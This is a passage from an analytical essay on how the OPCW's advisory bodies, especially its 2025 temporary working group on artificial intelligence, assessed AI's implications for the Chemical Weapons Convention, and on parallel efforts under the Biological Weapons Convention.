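By contrast, the conferences became less concerned about 3D printing. The early fear was that people might evade export controls by printing equipment for making chemical or biological weapons. In 2016 the speakers at Spiez found the technology excellent for prototypes and repairs, but less suited to making critical, high-performance parts on an industrial scale. Printing with living material was still a research tool for modelling tissue. Six years later, Brackmann and colleagues wrote that the technology had not so far developed as feared.

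They did not say how they had measured this, and "so far" leaves them room to change their minds. Still, a single review cannot produce this kind of result. The convergence group looked at each technology over two years and then disbanded, so it could recommend that others keep watching but could not withdraw or sharpen a warning, as a conference that returns to the same subjects can.

The reassessment also gives some reason to trust the organisers on AI. People who run a meeting to look for dangers have an incentive to keep finding them, but these organisers dropped one they had taken seriously. This is only one example, though, and the organisers reported it themselves.

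### What a conference can and cannot do

The convergence group had worked from existing evidence, whereas an invitation to Spiez was enough to prompt new evidence. Brackmann and colleagues write that being asked "What harm could your research do?" led many participants to see their own work differently. They give no figures, and they are hardly neutral, since Invernizzi co-wrote both their paper and the published account of the drug-discovery exercise. But the exercise is documented, and a treaty body probably would not have come across it. When the SAB discussed computational chemistry in 2016, it recorded no concern about misuse.

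The organisers also have freedoms that the OPCW lacks. They do not need consensus or a mandate from member states. They can treat chemistry and biology together, which is especially useful because the BWC has no scientific board, and they can discuss a subject without first negotiating which treaty it belongs to.

That informality gives the Spiez conferences less authority. In 2016 some legal scholars at Spiez suggested that certain nanotechnologies might fall outside both treaties. The participants concluded that the general purpose criteria would cover any that affect life processes by chemical or biological means. Their conclusion was sensible but not binding, since only the member states can settle what their treaties cover. The Director-General answered each of the convergence group's 19 recommendations in writing, if sometimes vaguely, but no one is obliged to answer the Spiez organisers.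 The organisers also could not have run the survey on "produced by synthesis", for which the Secretariat could ask every government about its own plants.

The SAB draws its members from states in every region and must record minority views. The Spiez hosts, by contrast, choose the subjects and the guests, and the series lasts as long as the Swiss government is willing to pay for it.

The conferences have had most effect where the OPCW took up their subjects itself. It had done so with AI by 2023, when it held a workshop on AI-assisted chemistry with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. Chemistry International (2023) describes a day and a half of talks on subjects including drug discovery, planning chemical syntheses and the use of AI in industry. The timing suggests that the Spiez talk helped to put AI on the agenda, but chemists everywhere were taking up AI in those years,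 and the OPCW might well have reached the subject anyway.

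## How have treaty bodies reviewed AI, and does the earlier model fit?

The SAB was discussing AI some years before the drug-discovery talk at Spiez. The AI group's final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), begins its account of this history in 2012, when the board noted that databases of biologically active chemicals were growing. Participants at a workshop in Brazil discussed uses of AI in 2017, and in 2018 the board gave the subject a section in its advice to the review conference. That account mentions neither the Spiez conferences nor the convergence group's 2014 report.

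The OPCW prepared for the AI group during 2024. In April the Director-General, Fernando Arias, met ten outside experts over two days. IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture took part, according to a civil society statement by the AiXist Consortium (2025). Arias announced the group in July. In October the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on AI and the CWC, with 190 participants from 46 member states.

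### A shorter, narrower study

The AI group had 15 members from 14 states. They came from the SAB, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of the SAB chaired the group, with Hajar Mousannif as vice-chair. Its mandate covered calendar year 2025, half as long as the convergence group's.

However, the group spent nine days in full meetings, as many as its predecessor. It met for three days in The Hague in April (OPCW, *Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025), three in Shanghai in June (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025) and three in September (OPCW, 2025). The members also met regularly online from March to November, and some gathered in December to draft the report. The European Union and the United States paid for the work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting.

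The Director-General gave the group a more specific task than the convergence group had received. The terms of reference named six technical areas, which the members divided among four subgroups. These covered chemical synthesis and automation; the quality and protection of data; prediction and sensors; and simulation and training. In each area, the members had to say what people could now do that they could not do before, considering both opportunities and risks.

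The group heard 26 presentations: 13 from invited experts, ten from its own members and three from OPCW staff. The members called the outside speakers' perspectives "the primary foundation" of their recommendations, so, like the convergence group, they relied heavily on what others chose to tell them.

### What the AI group found

Chemists use synthesis-planning software to work backwards from a molecule they want to the reactions that could make it. The members found that AI was speeding up both this work and the prediction of properties such as toxicity. They thought the OPCW could use such tools to anticipate dangerous chemicals that are not in the Schedules, but warned that the same tools could reduce the time and expertise someone needs to design a toxic chemical.

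The members paid particular attention to AI combined with automated laboratories. These include cloud laboratories, which customers operate over the internet, and self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses each experiment and robots carry it out. Such facilities were still most common in advanced research, but the members expected them to spread as companies sold modular equipment and remote access.

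Their main concern was detection. The traditional signs of a weapons programme may change if chemical work depends less on practical skill and people can direct it remotely, possibly from another country. This concern is reasonable, but remote access could also help with detection, because a company that runs experiments for customers can check who they are and what they order.

The most concrete proposal for verification was a system to process states' declarations of their chemical activities. It would digitise and translate the declarations and extract their data, and an expert could correct and approve every record. The members also suggested using AI to find inconsistencies in declarations, study satellite images before a mission, and help identify chemicals from instrument readings.

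These uses are sensible, but software that searches for inconsistencies would flag many cases in which countries read the treaty differently. The 2017 survey on "produced by synthesis" found that two countries can treat identical plants differently for this reason. The software could not determine which country was right.

Half of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, including staff, training and a secure chatbot. This emphasis is practical because the OPCW can buy software and hire people without outside cooperation. However, advice on misuse makes up a smaller share of the list than the subject's reputation might suggest.

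One recommendation combines the two. The members want the Secretariat to explore AI tools that could map the chemicals related to known warfare agents and identify possible new ways of making them, to prepare for future threats. This would resemble the drug-discovery exercise of 2021, but it would be defensive and more systematic. The results would be sensitive. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (March 2026) reports that the Secretariat had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the Council's previous session, including an advanced malware campaign. The members asked for the chatbot to run in an environment cut off from outside networks, but the recommendation on mapping includes no such condition.

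### The response so far

The OPCW published the report in March 2026, before the SAB had adopted it. Arias told the Council that the report still needed the board's adoption and then his endorsement, but that he wanted member states to have the information as a basis for discussion.

The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) lists 18 delegations that spoke on emerging technologies that same week, and records no decision. Germany called the recommendations well balanced and looked forward to "concrete steps" (Korczynski, 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*). The European Union asked that experts monitor AI continuously and offered more money (Attas, 2026, *Statement of the European Union*).

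India (2026) was more reserved. It took note of the recommendations but wanted member states to consult on them first, including on what they would cost and how they might change the Secretariat's structure and priorities. Hotchkiss and Mousannif's slides, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, describe the group's analysis as "policy-neutral", with political considerations left to the Director-General and the member states. India's point is fair, because a recommendation to hire data scientists is harder to keep policy-neutral than a finding about laboratory robots.

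The OPCW also faces severe fiscal constraints, according to Arias, who said that late payments by member states had forced it to take €3 million from its working capital in 2025. He warned that the Secretariat might not complete its planned industry inspections for 2026 because of poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in some countries. A government that values inspections could reasonably ask which ones a new AI system would replace.

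The SAB's next session was due on 5–8 May 2026. By early December the OPCW did not appear to have published the board's conclusions, a formal response from the Director-General, or any decision by member states on the recommendations. Member states appointed the next Director-General in 2025, so much of the follow-up will fall to someone who did not frame the group's question or choose its members.

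Some action came before approval. Korczynski welcomed the creation of posts for an AI adviser and a biochemistry science policy adviser. The AI post fits the group's advice to hire specialists. The biochemistry post is closer to the convergence group's request, 12 years earlier, that the Secretariat build its own knowledge of bioregulators.

### The two groups compared

A comparison has to rest on what the two groups did and wrote, because the AI group did not present the convergence group as its model.

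| | Convergence group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two years; four meetings, nine days in all | One year; three meetings, nine days in all, plus online meetings |
| Membership | 14 members, mostly from the SAB | 15 members from 14 states: SAB, universities and industry |
| Standard of evidence | What is realistic now, compared with existing routes | What has become possible, and what is likely soon |
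| Tacit knowledge | Scarce skill is a barrier, especially to building viruses | AI and automation may reduce reliance on skill |
| Recommendations | 19 | 16, half of them on the OPCW's own use of AI |
| Follow-up | Written response within three months; group not revived | Debated before adoption; two related advisory posts; no Council decision in March 2026 |

The two groups' standards of evidence look similar, and the AI group also said it avoided "speculative or long-term technological possibilities". But the groups can reach different answers, because a capability can be new and still be useless to someone who has an easier route. The AI group's question will therefore tend to lead to more concerns. That question also works for new chemicals and enabling technologies such as AI, where the convergence group's comparison was weak.

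The disagreement over skill is smaller than it looks. In 2014 the convergence group mainly described what it took to build a virus, whereas the AI group described chemistry. It is quite possible that robots have made some chemical work easier while virology still depends on experienced people. Both groups thought that skill limits misuse, but they differed on how long that limit would last.

The evidence on this point has improved less than one would like. In its executive summary, the AI group said that less dependence on tacit expertise "could alter" the traditional indicators, but did not say how far that dependence had fallen. Trials comparing what beginners can do with and without these tools, on harmless tasks, would provide the most useful evidence, but a panel that meets for nine days cannot run them.

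### The biological treaty

The BWC still has no scientific board, but IAP, the network of science academies, has tried to show what one could do. According to IAP, it brought together 38 technical experts from 32 countries in Trieste, Italy, on 27–28 February 2024 to act as a trial scientific advisory body for the treaty. The organisers, who worked with the US National Academies, chose AI as the test question.

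The experts discussed what AI might mean for biosecurity and international cooperation, first together and then in two smaller groups, with one participant playing the "Science Advisor". They stressed that AI would need continuous review. According to IAP (2024), the participants informally endorsed the resulting report, which made no recommendations.

The trial showed that a fairly large and varied group can agree on a description of AI's effects in two days. This matters because a body for the BWC would probably need a broad membership to be acceptable. But the organisers left out recommendations, the part most likely to divide people. The convergence group and the AI group had to advise on declarations, staff and money, where governments have something to lose. The Trieste experts also had no official mandate, so nobody was waiting to act on their answer or object to it.

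Formal talks are continuing in Geneva, in a working group that the BWC's review conference set up in 2022 to examine measures on seven topics, including scientific and technological developments. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) dates the group's ninth session to 17–21 August 2026. The talks had not produced a scientific body when the group met again on 7 December. In a video message to that meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that there was no permanent one, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported.

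The CWC's negotiators had an easier task in one respect, because they wrote scientific review into the treaty before it entered into force, while the BWC's members have to add it to a treaty that has operated since 1975. This limits how far the OPCW's experience applies to the BWC. The BWC has neither a standing board nor a Director-General, so its members would have to create most of the supporting institutions before they could copy the convergence group.

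### Does a temporary group suit AI?

The AI group's members raised the most obvious objection themselves, concluding that, given the pace of change, "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient". Halving the length of the study helped, but it did not shorten the wait for approval. The group drafted its report in December 2025, and the SAB was not due to meet until May 2026, 13 months after its previous session. Publishing in March shortened the delay for readers and had little downside, because under its 2011 rules the board could not change the report.

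The members recommended continuous monitoring, through regular assessments by Secretariat staff, meetings of experts, smaller SAB groups, or a mix of these. The Director-General had already accepted the principle, writing in a response to the board that emerging technologies need "close and continuous examination" (OPCW, 2025). But the recommendation doesn't set a timetable or specify which developments should prompt a new assessment. The convergence group did suggest a five-year interval, and the OPCW still did not revive the group.

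There is more reason for optimism this time, because an AI adviser on the staff can monitor developments between reviews. In 2025 the Secretariat also introduced an AI-supported platform that scans publications, patents and news, although its stated purpose is to find technology that might be useful to the OPCW. But staff work for the Director-General, so their monitoring would need regular outside review to match the SAB's independence.

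Access to evidence is a harder problem. The convergence group could learn a good deal about industrial biology from journals and company announcements, but the companies that build and sell AI systems hold much of the relevant information, including what people ask the systems to do. The AI group recommended a list of signs of misuse for national authorities and suggested including unusual query patterns on synthesis-planning platforms. An authority cannot see such patterns unless the company looks for them and shares what it finds.

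The OPCW has no direct power over these companies, so the group asked it to keep a list of suppliers, tell them about the risks, and build partnerships with developers and scientific publishers. This may work well with firms that want to cooperate, but the suppliers that most need persuading may be the least willing to listen. The approach is also less promising for open-source tools, which people can run on their own computers. The AI Research Challenge, an OPCW research competition, could provide some independent evidence about detecting chemicals, but not about how customers use commercial products.

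The treaty offers a way around this through its members. Article VII obliges each of them to adopt national measures to implement the CWC, and governments can require companies on their territory to take steps that the OPCW can only request, such as reporting suspicious use. Whether governments will adopt such rules is a political question, and the decisions of those with large AI industries would matter most.

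The breadth of the ban is the strongest argument for reviewing AI under the CWC. The general purpose criterion applies to a toxic chemical whether a person or a computer designed it, and it also covers substances outside the Schedules. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, an unscheduled frog toxin that chemists can also synthesise. Arias replied that the ban covers such a use whether the toxin comes from an animal or a laboratory. The member states did not need to amend the treaty or wait for a scientific panel.

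The same case shows that the rule settles little on its own. The five governments had to rely on national investigations to make their finding, Russia circulated notes in reply, and the Council kept the matter open. AI would add a difficulty at an earlier stage, because the criterion depends on what someone intends to do with a chemical, and a list of predicted molecules is not yet a chemical. The CWC also bans developing chemical weapons and helping others to do so, which could cover a person who used software to design one. It is much less clear what the treaty requires of a company whose product gives the same results to a drug researcher and a poisoner.
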